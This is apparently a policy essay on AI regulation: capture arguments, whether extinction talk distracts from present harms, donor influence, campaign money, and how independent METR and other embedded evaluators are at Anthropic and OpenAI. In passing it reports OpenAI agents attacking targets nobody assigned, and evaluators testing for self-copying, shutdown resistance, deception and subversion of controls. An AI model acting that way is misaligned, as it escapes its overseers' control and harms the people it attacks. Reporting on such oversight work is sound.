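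Until there is such evidence, the companies' past behaviour is the best guide, and most of it counts against Andreessen's theory. Technology companies have seldom lobbied for barriers to entry. One congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that trade associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI, and the researchers add that many companies support regulation far less in private than in public. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, although its cost threshold would have exempted nearly all their smaller competitors. If strict rules were an effective way to shut out start-ups, we would expect the biggest companies to have asked for more of them.

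The main exception is Altman's 2023 request for a licensing agency, since a licence is the kind of barrier that Stigler described. But Altman wanted to spare small companies, and he later turned against the idea. Anthropic is the other exception, because it has asked for binding rules more consistently than its rivals. It could still be pursuing the strategy that Sacks describes, but its support for revenue thresholds and for a delay that would slow its own work is hard to explain that way.

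### Why sincerity doesn't settle it

Defenders of Amodei often answer the charge of capture by saying that he means what he says. He probably does, since he was working on the risks of AI in 2016, years before he had a company to protect. But his sincerity doesn't rebut the charge, because Stigler's theory does not depend on anybody lying. Yandle's Baptists were sincere, and the bootleggers still made money. A founder can be both, honestly afraid of AI and also a little quicker to notice dangers in other people's products than in their own. R Street makes much the same point, saying that such alliances "need not be cynical".

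A selfish motive doesn't settle whether a rule is a case of capture either. In 1986 DuPont, the world's largest maker of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, publicly supported international limits on them. It was developing substitutes and had good reason to expect limits would create a market for them. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol the next year, and the ozone layer is now recovering. DuPont was a bootlegger by Yandle's definition, but the treaty was not capture by the definition Wei and colleagues use, because the public got what it needed.

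## Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter asking for a pause cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Margaret Mitchell and others. The paper argued that a language model strings words together by probability, without understanding them, and that ever larger models spread prejudice and waste energy. The researchers were unhappy that the letter used their work to support a warning about superhuman machines. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

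### What the critics say

A few days after the letter appeared, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) objected in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with some of the letter's requests, such as watermarks to help people tell real media from synthetic. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" about imaginary digital minds overshadowed these requests, and that the letter addressed none of the harms already occurring: the exploitation of workers and "massive data theft", a flood of synthetic media that reproduces prejudice, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

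Part of their complaint is that people who imagine the machine as a being with its own aims may blame it and forget the company that built it. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders," they wrote. They wanted the law to make companies disclose their training data and model designs and take responsibility for what their products produce. They also wanted a say for the people most affected, including gig workers, artists, and the workers who suffer trauma from filtering the worst material out of these systems.

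The critics were a little unfair to the letter, which also asked whether machines should flood the world with propaganda or automate away all the jobs. But it put those questions next to one about losing control of civilisation, and newspapers mostly reported that one.

Meredith Whittaker of Signal makes a similar objection. In an October 2026 BBC interview, reported in Mohan's *Executiva que comanda o Signal contesta previsões de 'apocalipse de IA'* (2026), she rejected predictions of an AI apocalypse and said the danger was careless use. In the Serbian version, *Prava pretnja je nesmotrena upotreba veštačke inteligencije, a ne sama AI* (BBC, 2026), she calls the fear that AI will turn on humanity scientifically unfounded, although she considers the risk from AI very real. "Unfounded" is too strong after the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had given them, but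 she is right that nobody has evidence of the catastrophe itself.

Meredith Whittaker, Signal's president, worries most about AI agents. Signal scrambles a message so that only the recipient's phone can unscramble it. An agent with permission to use that phone can read the message once it is unscrambled, so the encryption no longer protects it. Nolan (2025), in *Signal’s president warns AI agents are an existential threat to secure messaging*, reported her view that people and businesses are unprepared for this. Constantin (2026), in *Signal's Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots 'are not your friends'*, reported that she calls such agents a backdoor to private data. Amodei is also afraid of agents with wide access to computers.

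Other critics think the alarm is a sales pitch. In November, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, compared it to a moral panic, in which authorities usually frighten the public about some marginal group. Here the people spreading the fear are selling the product, and saying that it could destroy civilisation advertises how powerful it is. Luccioni and LaCroix think this diverts attention from real harms while the companies ask for capital, energy and looser environmental rules. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, made the same complaint two days after Amodei's September essay, with data centres and AI weapons as her examples. The alarm may well impress investors, but it also gives legislators a reason to block the product, which weakens the claim that it is a sales pitch.

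### TESCREAL

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres have a more ambitious version of the objection. They coined the acronym TESCREAL while Torres was editing a series on eugenics for the website that published Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a conversation between the two. The letters stand for seven overlapping ideologies:

- Transhumanism: people should use technology to enhance themselves, for instance with far longer lives or new senses.
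- Extropianism: an exuberant Californian form of transhumanism from around 1990, which expects improvement without limit.
- Singularitarianism: the singularity that Thiel looked forward to is coming, and people should help it to go well.
- Cosmism: in its modern form, people should merge with machines and spread through space.
- Rationalism: here, the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's essays on clear thinking.
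- Effective altruism: people should use evidence and calculation to do as much good as they can.
- Longtermism: improving the very distant future is a leading moral priority.

In their 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres asked why anyone wants to build artificial general intelligence, a machine that can do almost any mental task. They trace the values behind that goal to eugenics, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's institute, DAIR. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society soon afterwards. The later movements shared members and donors with the earlier ones and, Gebru and Torres think, inherited their habit of ranking minds by intelligence and treating more of it as better.

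Gebru and Torres then argue that all seven promise something like paradise, with people living in space as immortal or digital beings. A technology that could deliver this could also destroy humanity, so believers conclude that they had better build it first and build it safely. And if trillions of future people are at stake, an injury to one group of people now counts for very little. In the paper's account, this reasoning has led to a race to build a machine that nobody can properly test, and companies use the language of safety to avoid answering for the harm they do on the way. Gebru and Torres would rather have systems built for defined tasks.

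Some advocates of caution do talk as Gebru and Torres describe. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) quotes Max Tegmark, who was asked in 2023 about dangers such as biometric surveillance and answered that once everyone is extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter". This is a poor argument unless extinction is nearly certain. If the probability of extinction is 1%, there is a 99% chance that surveillance will still matter. Gebru and Torres can also point to Nick Bostrom, who apologised in January 2023 for an old email in which he wrote that Black people were less intelligent than white people.

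But an idea's origins don't show that it is false. Ronald Fisher was a committed eugenicist, and medical researchers still use his statistics to find out whether drugs work. Researchers can test whether an AI agent can copy itself to another computer and resist shutdown, and Julian Huxley's opinions have no bearing on the result. A fair answer is that Gebru and Torres are mostly writing about values. A movement with this history might well overlook certain people when it decides which harms count. The history is a good reason to check whether it does, but doesn't prove that it does.

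In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan asks whether the label is informative. It covers both Thiel, who welcomed the singularity, and Yudkowsky, who wants governments to prevent it. Steve Bannon and Prince Harry signed the 2025 statement against superintelligence, and neither is an obvious transhumanist. The case for caution also does not depend on trillions of future people. Extinction would kill the 8 billion people alive now, including everyone Gebru and Torres want to protect.

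### Three different claims

People who call extinction talk a distraction may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Extinction talk makes the public care less about present harms | People who read about extinction worry less about present harms than people who don't |
| It shifts money and researchers | Funders or scientists leave work on present harms for work on catastrophe, or newcomers choose catastrophe instead |
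| It shifts laws and official attention | Legislators or agencies drop a rule on present harms because catastrophe takes up their time |

### What readers worry about

Only the claim about public concern has been tested directly. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi recruited participants through Prolific, a company that supplies paid survey respondents, balanced the samples for gender and political ideology, and let nobody take part twice.

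Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in subject but not in tone. One group read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Another read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. In the February study, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various possible outcomes. In May they rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how big its impact would be, and in June they rated all three.

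The table shows how reading about catastrophe changed the ratings. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests a few will look significant by chance, so they corrected for it. An asterisk marks the changes that remained significant at the 5% level after this correction.

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
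| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Participants who read the catastrophe headlines became more worried about catastrophe but, on the whole, no less worried about present harms. The only result that suggests distraction is a drop of 0.42 in the May study, which narrowly missed significance after correction (p = 0.051, against a threshold of 0.05). The drop did not appear in the larger June study. Throughout, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones and about equal in impact.

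These experiments are good evidence of how a few headlines affect a reader. They can't show the effect of years of coverage, and Hoes and Gilardi collected the data two years before the heads of the AI companies started asking for a slowdown. They also provide little evidence about funding or legislation. A reader can rate two dangers nine out of ten without giving up either, but a Senate committee with time for only one hearing has to choose. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, similarly treat the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but consider the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention an open question.

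### The argument, premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues restated the distraction objection as a formal argument. The first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they ask to regulate themselves, lets companies frame public discussion around the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet. The second premise is that if such talk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

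They ask whether each effect blamed on extinction talk is real, whether the talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than extinction talk. Executives are prominent in the AI debate because they are rich and powerful. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated debates about policy on their industries, usually by playing down the dangers.

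Swoboda and colleagues found little sign that companies steer discussion towards the future. When Google's Gemini produced historically inaccurate and biased pictures in early 2024, Sundar Pichai called them "unacceptable" and the company switched the feature off. Governor Newsom of California signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed SB 1047, which aimed to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI.

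They dispute the second premise, arguing that attention is not a fixed quantity and that fear of a very large risk may lead people to examine smaller ones as well. They concede some trade-offs. Removing prejudiced text from the training data, for example, might make a model much fairer without helping to prevent extinction.

Swoboda and colleagues' point about causes is convincing and removes much of the objection's force. Their examples are weaker. One bill signed and another vetoed can show that politicians have not forgotten present harms, but politicians might still have done more without the talk of extinction. The example of Newsom is also out of date. He signed SB 53 eight months after the paper appeared, and two more states have followed, so the effect on legislation that Swoboda and colleagues doubted has now occurred, though this does not show whether it came at the expense of anything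 else.

### Money and researchers

The best data on researchers come from a November 2026 study by Silva and Oduro, who used a language model to sort 69,290 papers by title and abstract. The papers were accepted by ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics between 2020 and 2025. "Safety" meant work on preventing misalignment, misuse and loss of control in highly capable systems, and "ethics" meant work on harms to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. A second model's results mostly matched the first's.

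| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | 34 (0.5% of all papers) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| Ethics papers | 318 | 1,213 (6.0%) |

Safety papers overtook ethics papers in 2025, but the number of ethics papers also nearly quadrupled, and their share of the total held steady at between 5% and 7%. If safety had drawn many researchers away from ethics, that share should have fallen. It did fall at the conferences on machine learning and language processing, to 4.2% in 2025, which gives the critics some support. These figures don't show how many of the new safety researchers would otherwise have studied discrimination. Some would presumably have worked on making models more capable.

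Most of the safety papers have little to do with extinction. Nearly three quarters are about studying the inner workings of models, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave. Only 28 of the 2,182 deal mainly with biological risk, dangerous abilities, scheming, or how to control an AI that might resist.

The same study provides some of the evidence missing from Gebru and Torres's history. Only 11% of the safety papers mention harm to people or social groups in their abstracts, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Eight of the safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. The definitions exaggerate this contrast, because Silva and Oduro told the model to count most work on social bias as ethics, as they acknowledge. But some of the omissions matter however the papers are classified. Several papers found that filters for toxic language work badly for speakers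 of African American English. The filters were meant to make AI safe but were hurting people, and safety researchers had left the problem to others, since all of these papers were classed as ethics.

The data on money are much worse. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Grunewald, now three years old, which found that funders were still supporting AI ethics organisations and that public interest in the subject was steady or growing. Tallinn's estimate of under $1 billion a year for safety has no well-known counterpart for work on present harms, and the two fields overlap enough to make any total debatable. It would also help to know where donors would otherwise have given their money. Moskovitz and Tuna's spending on AI safety, for instance, may be more likely to reduce their giving to global health than to reduce funding for research on biased algorithms.

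### Laws and official attention

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, examined 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Altman, Amodei and Bengio testified. Leach classes ten of the witnesses as industry representatives, but the paper is inconsistent about the total number of witnesses, giving both 16 and 21. Present harms did get pushed aside, but talk of extinction was not the main reason. Leach found three recurring themes: AI would bring enormous benefits, nobody could stop it, and America had to stay ahead. Altman spoke of one day curing cancer, and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell valued success at $14 quadrillion or more. Senator Richard Blumenthal said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen."

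Two of the six hearings were about present problems, one on AI's effect on journalism and one on deepfakes in elections, and Margaret Mitchell testified at the last one. So the critics were right that the hearings neglected present harms, but optimism about AI seems to have contributed more to that neglect than fear of AI did.

Laws provide evidence on both sides. Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, argues that enthusiasm for AI safety changed the European AI Act. In the 2021 draft, "safety" mostly meant the safety of people, but by December 2023 the European Parliament was promising in a press release that AI itself would be safe. This evidence is thin because it compares a legal text with a press release, and Parliament promised respect for fundamental rights in the same sentence. The final Act kept its rules on systems that decide who gets a job or a loan, and added duties for the most capable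 models. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems by up to 16 months, but it cited late technical standards and the burden on business.

California also acted on both concerns. Its civil rights regulator brought in rules on discrimination by automated hiring tools in October 2025. Newsom signed a law on companion chatbots, prompted partly by teenage suicides, two weeks after he signed SB 53.

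The British government explicitly shifted its attention in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. But ministers were choosing national security more than the prevention of extinction, and they also gave the institute a team on criminal misuse, which covers fraud and images of child abuse. A government that dislikes regulation can also drop concerns about extinction and present harms together. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that the American standards agency had told its partners to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives.

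*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the British House of Lords thought fears of an apocalypse were exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, though it accepted that nobody could rule out a catastrophe.

The critics' best evidence is the companies' own safety frameworks, which set out which abilities would make a company stop or add protections. According to Silva and Oduro, most cover biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but have no trigger for discrimination. They found two exceptions. Nvidia's framework sends "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an ethics committee for mandatory review, and the framework from Cohere, a Canadian company, covers harm in ordinary use.

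The companies have a reasonable excuse, because these frameworks are for dangers that appear when a model reaches a new level of ability, and a weak model can discriminate as easily as a strong one. But SB 53 legally requires such frameworks, and it defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. If a hiring tool rejected 100,000 people because of their race, its developer would not have to report it under that law. Other laws forbid the discrimination, but applicants generally have to discover it themselves.

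### Rules that would serve both

After the September calls for a slowdown, several people on the American left refused to choose between the two concerns. Fight for the Future's *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) called for strict rules to hold companies accountable for the harm they have already done and to prevent more. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, urged readers of *The Nation* to be afraid and regulate aggressively. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) connects the two concerns in theory, arguing that the harm AI does now can make other catastrophes more likely. For instance, a country whose citizens no longer believe anything they read will handle a pandemic badly.

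Incident reporting is the rule that could most easily address both extinction risk and present harms. A state that already collects reports of models escaping control could also collect reports of welfare systems that wrongly cut off families' benefits. An independent auditor inside a company could also serve both purposes by testing whether a model helps with biological weapons and whether it makes more mistakes about some groups than others. The contract would have to specify both tests, because otherwise the auditor will run only the one the law requires. Limits on what an AI agent may do without its owner's permission would protect the private messages that concern Whittaker and give a misbehaving agent fewer ways to cause harm.

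Liability fits present harms better. Someone rejected by a hiring tool can sue if the law gives them access to the evidence, and the company can pay. Liability is also what Gebru and her co-authors meant by making builders answerable for their products. Like the product liability Sacks prefers, it does much less against a catastrophe.

The two concerns conflict over disclosure. Gebru and her co-authors want companies to publish their training data and the designs of their models. Someone who thinks the next model could help build a biological weapon will not want its design published, because rivals and hostile governments could copy it. Confidential inspection would satisfy that person, but an artist still could not find out whether a company had trained a model on her paintings.

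## Do their money and expertise give them too much influence?

Confidential inspection works only if people trust the inspectors, and legislators have to trust the advisers who explain AI to them. Founders and their foundations fund many of these inspectors and advisers, as well as research and election campaigns. Most of these payments are on the public record, but it is much harder to show that any of them changed a decision.

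### Advisers on a donor's payroll

In October 2023 *Politico* published Brendan Bordelon's article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It reported that Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that Moskovitz and Tuna finance, was paying for more than a dozen fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that places people with technical knowledge in government. Open Philanthropy had largely created Horizon and set aside nearly $3 million for its first fellows.

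Congress accepts such help because it is short of experts. It closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and congressional offices pay far less than technology companies. The House lets an outside organisation pay a fellow as long as the fellow's duties don't benefit that organisation. The Senate applies its conflict-of-interest code to fellows who stay more than about three months. Federal agencies can borrow staff from non-profits under a 1970 law, and the usual conflict-of-interest laws still apply to those staff.

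These rules suit a sponsor with something to sell. If an aircraft maker pays a fellow's salary, the office can keep the fellow away from aircraft contracts. Open Philanthropy mainly wanted officials to take catastrophic risk seriously, and a fellow could serve that aim by writing an honest memo that made nobody any money. There was still some financial interest, since Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic.

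Remco Zwetsloot, who ran Horizon, told Politico that it was not pursuing any particular policy agenda and did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. That is a reasonable answer to the charge of giving orders, but it doesn't address the possibility that people who already worry about catastrophe are more likely to apply, which would give a donor sympathetic staff without asking for them. Testing this would require comparing offices that had fellows with similar offices that did not. Bordelon documented the salaries and placements but inferred the takeover, and that inference looks shaky now because three years later Congress has still passed no law on frontier AI safety.

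The evidence of influence on the executive branch is better. In December 2023 Politico reported that the RAND Corporation, a large think tank, had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI, including the rule that developers must tell the government about their most powerful models. Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biological threats. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

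The same month, Politico found that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were financially supporting a different group of AI fellows in Congress through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. If Horizon's fellows all left, some offices would rely on fellows sponsored by companies that sell AI, and others would have no AI fellows.

### A field with few funders

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), argued that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk had merged into one community that both recruits members and produces knowledge. They studied careers advice, online forums, forecasting, technical research and prize competitions. A student might read a careers website, join a forum, win an essay prize, get a research grant and end up at an AI company or think tank, and the money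 at every stage could come from the same two or three donors. Members then cite one another's forecasts. If ten members all learned an argument in the same place, their agreement may be little stronger evidence for it than one member's opinion. Silva and Oduro, who draw on this work, describe the community as "dynamic, yet insular" and say that it developed mainly outside universities.

The concentration of money is well documented. The researcher Stephen McAleese estimated in 2023 that Open Philanthropy alone had spent about $336 million on AI safety. The sums have grown since. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models, reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. In 2024 Congress allotted the government's AI Safety Institute up to $10 million for the year.

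It is less clear that donors get the conclusions they pay for. In 2023 Open Philanthropy ran an essay contest with $225,000 in prizes and gave several of them to sceptics, one of whom argued that deceptive AI was less than 1% likely by default. A donor who wanted only agreement would not have done that. Still, Open Philanthropy chose the questions, and this may matter more than the answers, because a researcher who thinks the whole subject is a mistake probably won't spend a year on an essay about it.

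The problem is probably worst among think tanks and evaluators. Universities and AI companies employ many of the people who write technical safety papers, so a handful of foundations can hardly be funding all of that work. But few universities will pay someone to test an unreleased model or draft a licensing law. People who want to do that full time have mostly had to seek funding from Moskovitz and Tuna, Tallinn, or an AI company. Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested in Anthropic, so even if they give away all their profits, the field of AI safety has more money when Anthropic does well.

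### Election money on both sides

The largest campaign fund in this debate, Leading the Future, belongs to opponents of strict regulation. It is a super PAC, a US campaign group that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. It started in August 2025 and said it had raised $125 million, including pledges, by the end of that year. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife Anna gave $25 million, and Andreessen's firm gave at least as much. The group wants a single national standard for AI instead of different state laws. Meta put about $65 million into separate groups that back state politicians friendly to the industry.

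On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, run the group and hoped to raise at least $50 million. Public First Action is a non-profit, so unlike a super PAC it does not have to name its donors. Anthropic announced its own gift, but the arrangement is still awkward for a campaign that wants more openness about AI.

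Leading the Future's first announced target was Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, who was running for Congress. Its advertisements attacked his past work for the data company Palantir, though one of Palantir's founders, Joe Lonsdale, was among the group's donors. The cryptocurrency industry had used the same method in 2024, when its super PAC spent about $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, mostly on advertisements about subjects other than cryptocurrency, and he lost. Voters learn little about AI from such a campaign, but it may discourage other politicians from sponsoring AI bills. This effect is plausible, though almost impossible to measure, because it would consist of bills that were never introduced.

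The money had little effect in the November 2026 elections. The newsletter Transformer judged that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and the groups favouring safety had done well, although AI did not seem to have decided many races outside some local ones. The results are only weak evidence that voters punished the industry, because the Democrats won both houses by wide margins, and in such an election many candidates win or lose regardless of who pays for their advertisements.

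Brockman helped to fund Leading the Future, a group that attacked a safety law's author, yet in November he and Altman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. His best-known explanation for his donations predates that statement. When he began giving, he wrote that being in favour of AI does not mean opposing regulation, and he later told *Wired* that his donations served the mission of making AI benefit everyone. The two positions are an odd combination, but they are not strictly contradictory. Leading the Future opposes strict state laws, and the November proposal is for an agreement among laboratories, so someone could support both and never have to accept a binding rule. This won't reassure anyone who read the November statement as a request for regulation.

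### Who chooses and pays the evaluators?

Amodei's September plan depends on embedded evaluators and names METR as an example. Five days later, Karpf asked who would pay them, and how well. He kept seeing Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. An evaluator with the same skills who works beside Anthropic's staff for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for one of those jobs. If evaluators earn as much as the staff, their salaries will probably come from people with money in Anthropic. This reminded Karpf of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books. Enron paid the firm $52 million in 2000, about half of it for consulting.

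METR's recent fundraising weakens the part of the argument about low pay. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) puts METR's staff at about 35, so the $71 million raised comes to roughly $2 million per person. Much of that will go on computing and new staff, but METR can evidently afford decent salaries, though the concern about where the money comes from remains.

Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, answers the question in that title with a flat no. METR itself has disclosed much of the evidence, including that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. METR takes no cash from the companies but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges values at millions of dollars.

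The rest concerns Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It funded the research centre that METR split off from. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, the company's president. METR has mostly cut its financial tie to Coefficient, but its recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient funded. Gyges suspects that everybody understood the money would end up at METR, but admits to having no proof.

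The family and funding connections are facts, and METR would probably fail the independence test that American accountants have to pass. But Gyges goes well beyond this evidence in calling Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors a "malicious lie". METR had claimed less for itself than its admirers did. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* excerpts an earlier statement in which METR explained that it had not intended to claim "to be providing meaningful oversight or accountability". It wanted to develop tests that others, including governments, could use.

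Gyges also thinks METR is far too small to watch a company with thousands of employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's biggest investigation of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people a little over eleven weeks, or about half of one person's working year.

Karpf stresses that bank examiners have legal power, but the years before 2008 show that this isn't enough. The Office of Thrift Supervision had full legal power over Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail. The office was funded by fees from the institutions it supervised, and Washington Mutual paid at least an eighth of them. A Senate inquiry found that the office had recorded serious problems for years and done little about them, and Congress abolished it. A government evaluator can therefore still depend too much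 on one company.

Karpf complains more broadly that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic. The government would require the whole industry to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out, so its rivals would bear most of the new costs. He prefers the approach of Lina Khan, the former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the commission could already be much tougher on AI companies under existing law. His complaint is a fair warning about letting one company write the rules, but it is less persuasive about evaluators, because the assessors who went into Anthropic that autumn published findings that the company might have preferred to keep private.

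### What the evaluators may publish

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, set out the company's terms. Evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially, and METR would publish its results. Six METR employees got desks, company equipment and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require them to remove information in categories agreed beforehand, and it decides what falls into those categories.

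Anthropic also named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. Accenture had formed a business group with Anthropic in December 2025 to help companies adopt Claude. A firm that earns fees by helping companies adopt a product has a reason to evaluate it leniently, so Karpf's comparison with Arthur Andersen seems to fit Accenture better than METR.

METR's publications that autumn came out under three different sets of terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that the reviewers were working under an older agreement. METR (2026) also tested Claude Mythos 5.2 and published a summary that Anthropic had been able to edit. METR's most important report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), measured how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

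| METR's work | Published | What METR saw | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of a risk report | 20 October | The company's internal report | Veto it or redact it; Anthropic did neither |
| Assessment of AI-assisted research | 5 November | Internal data, and about fifteen interviews with staff | Redact non-public information; it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |
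| Tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | The model, plus some information from the company | Review and edit a summary, which METR then approved |

Anthropic had the most power over the first of these reviews and did not use it, probably because the reviewers had seen little that was secret. METR saw much more secret material but could publish far less of its evidence. Any embedded evaluator, however honest, will face this problem, because the inside information that makes its work valuable is also what the company most wants to protect.

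METR did publish its main conclusion. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It also had the right to tell readers that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. These protections are useful, but the finding is not much of a test of METR's independence, because a company about to sell shares may not object to a report that its research has doubled in speed. A harder test will come when evaluators conclude that a profitable model should not be released.

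In September, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that if evaluators assess a company and report only a verdict, nobody can tell whether they did a good job. Publishing the evidence lets other scientists judge the evaluators and makes it harder for a company to pick friendly ones. The November report fell short of that standard because of a choice made by Anthropic, not METR.

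A committee of the British House of Commons then tried to see the redacted parts, and its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November. White (2026), the head of Anthropic's British and Irish business, replied a week later that the company could not provide the full report, because the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other AI developers to move faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Helping other developers to move faster is a serious concern for anybody who wants AI to slow down, but a company could cite it to hide almost anything, and so far only Anthropic decides when it applies.

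OpenAI's terms are narrower. On 12 September Altman promised outside evaluators employee-level access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the programme as much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but agreed that the pilot did not meet the pledge, and noted that OpenAI had presented it as fulfilling the White House accord without mentioning the pledge.

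The individual agreements are limited in scope. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to check whether OpenAI's own tests catch behaviour such as deception. The visit would not cover a model that starts to misbehave after it ends. However, Apollo negotiated the right to explain publicly what limits it worked under, and OpenAI's protocols cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which at least slow the revolving door Karpf described. American law similarly requires senior bank examiners to wait, generally for a year, before taking a job at a bank they examined.

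Bank examiners can order a bank to change what it does, but they publish almost nothing about individual banks because their reports are confidential by law. The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI can tell the public a fair amount but can't order anyone to do anything. Gyges points out that evaluators who annoy their host too much can lose their access. A company that threw METR out would be hurt by bad publicity, but no one knows how badly, because no company has tried it.

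### Who should set the terms?

Nobody elected Amodei, Altman or Moskovitz, so it is reasonable to ask why their views should count for so much. Their views carry weight partly because governments asked for them. Oxford Political Review's *Private Sector Firms Are Telling the Stories* traces this to the 1980s and 1990s, when many rich countries outsourced their technology and lost the staff who understood it. Officials came to treat the heads of AI companies as impartial experts even though they were also selling AI. When Senator Chuck Schumer held a closed meeting on regulating AI in September 2023, 13 of the 22 reported guests ran technology companies. A White House meeting on AI infrastructure a year later included nobody from universities or civil society.

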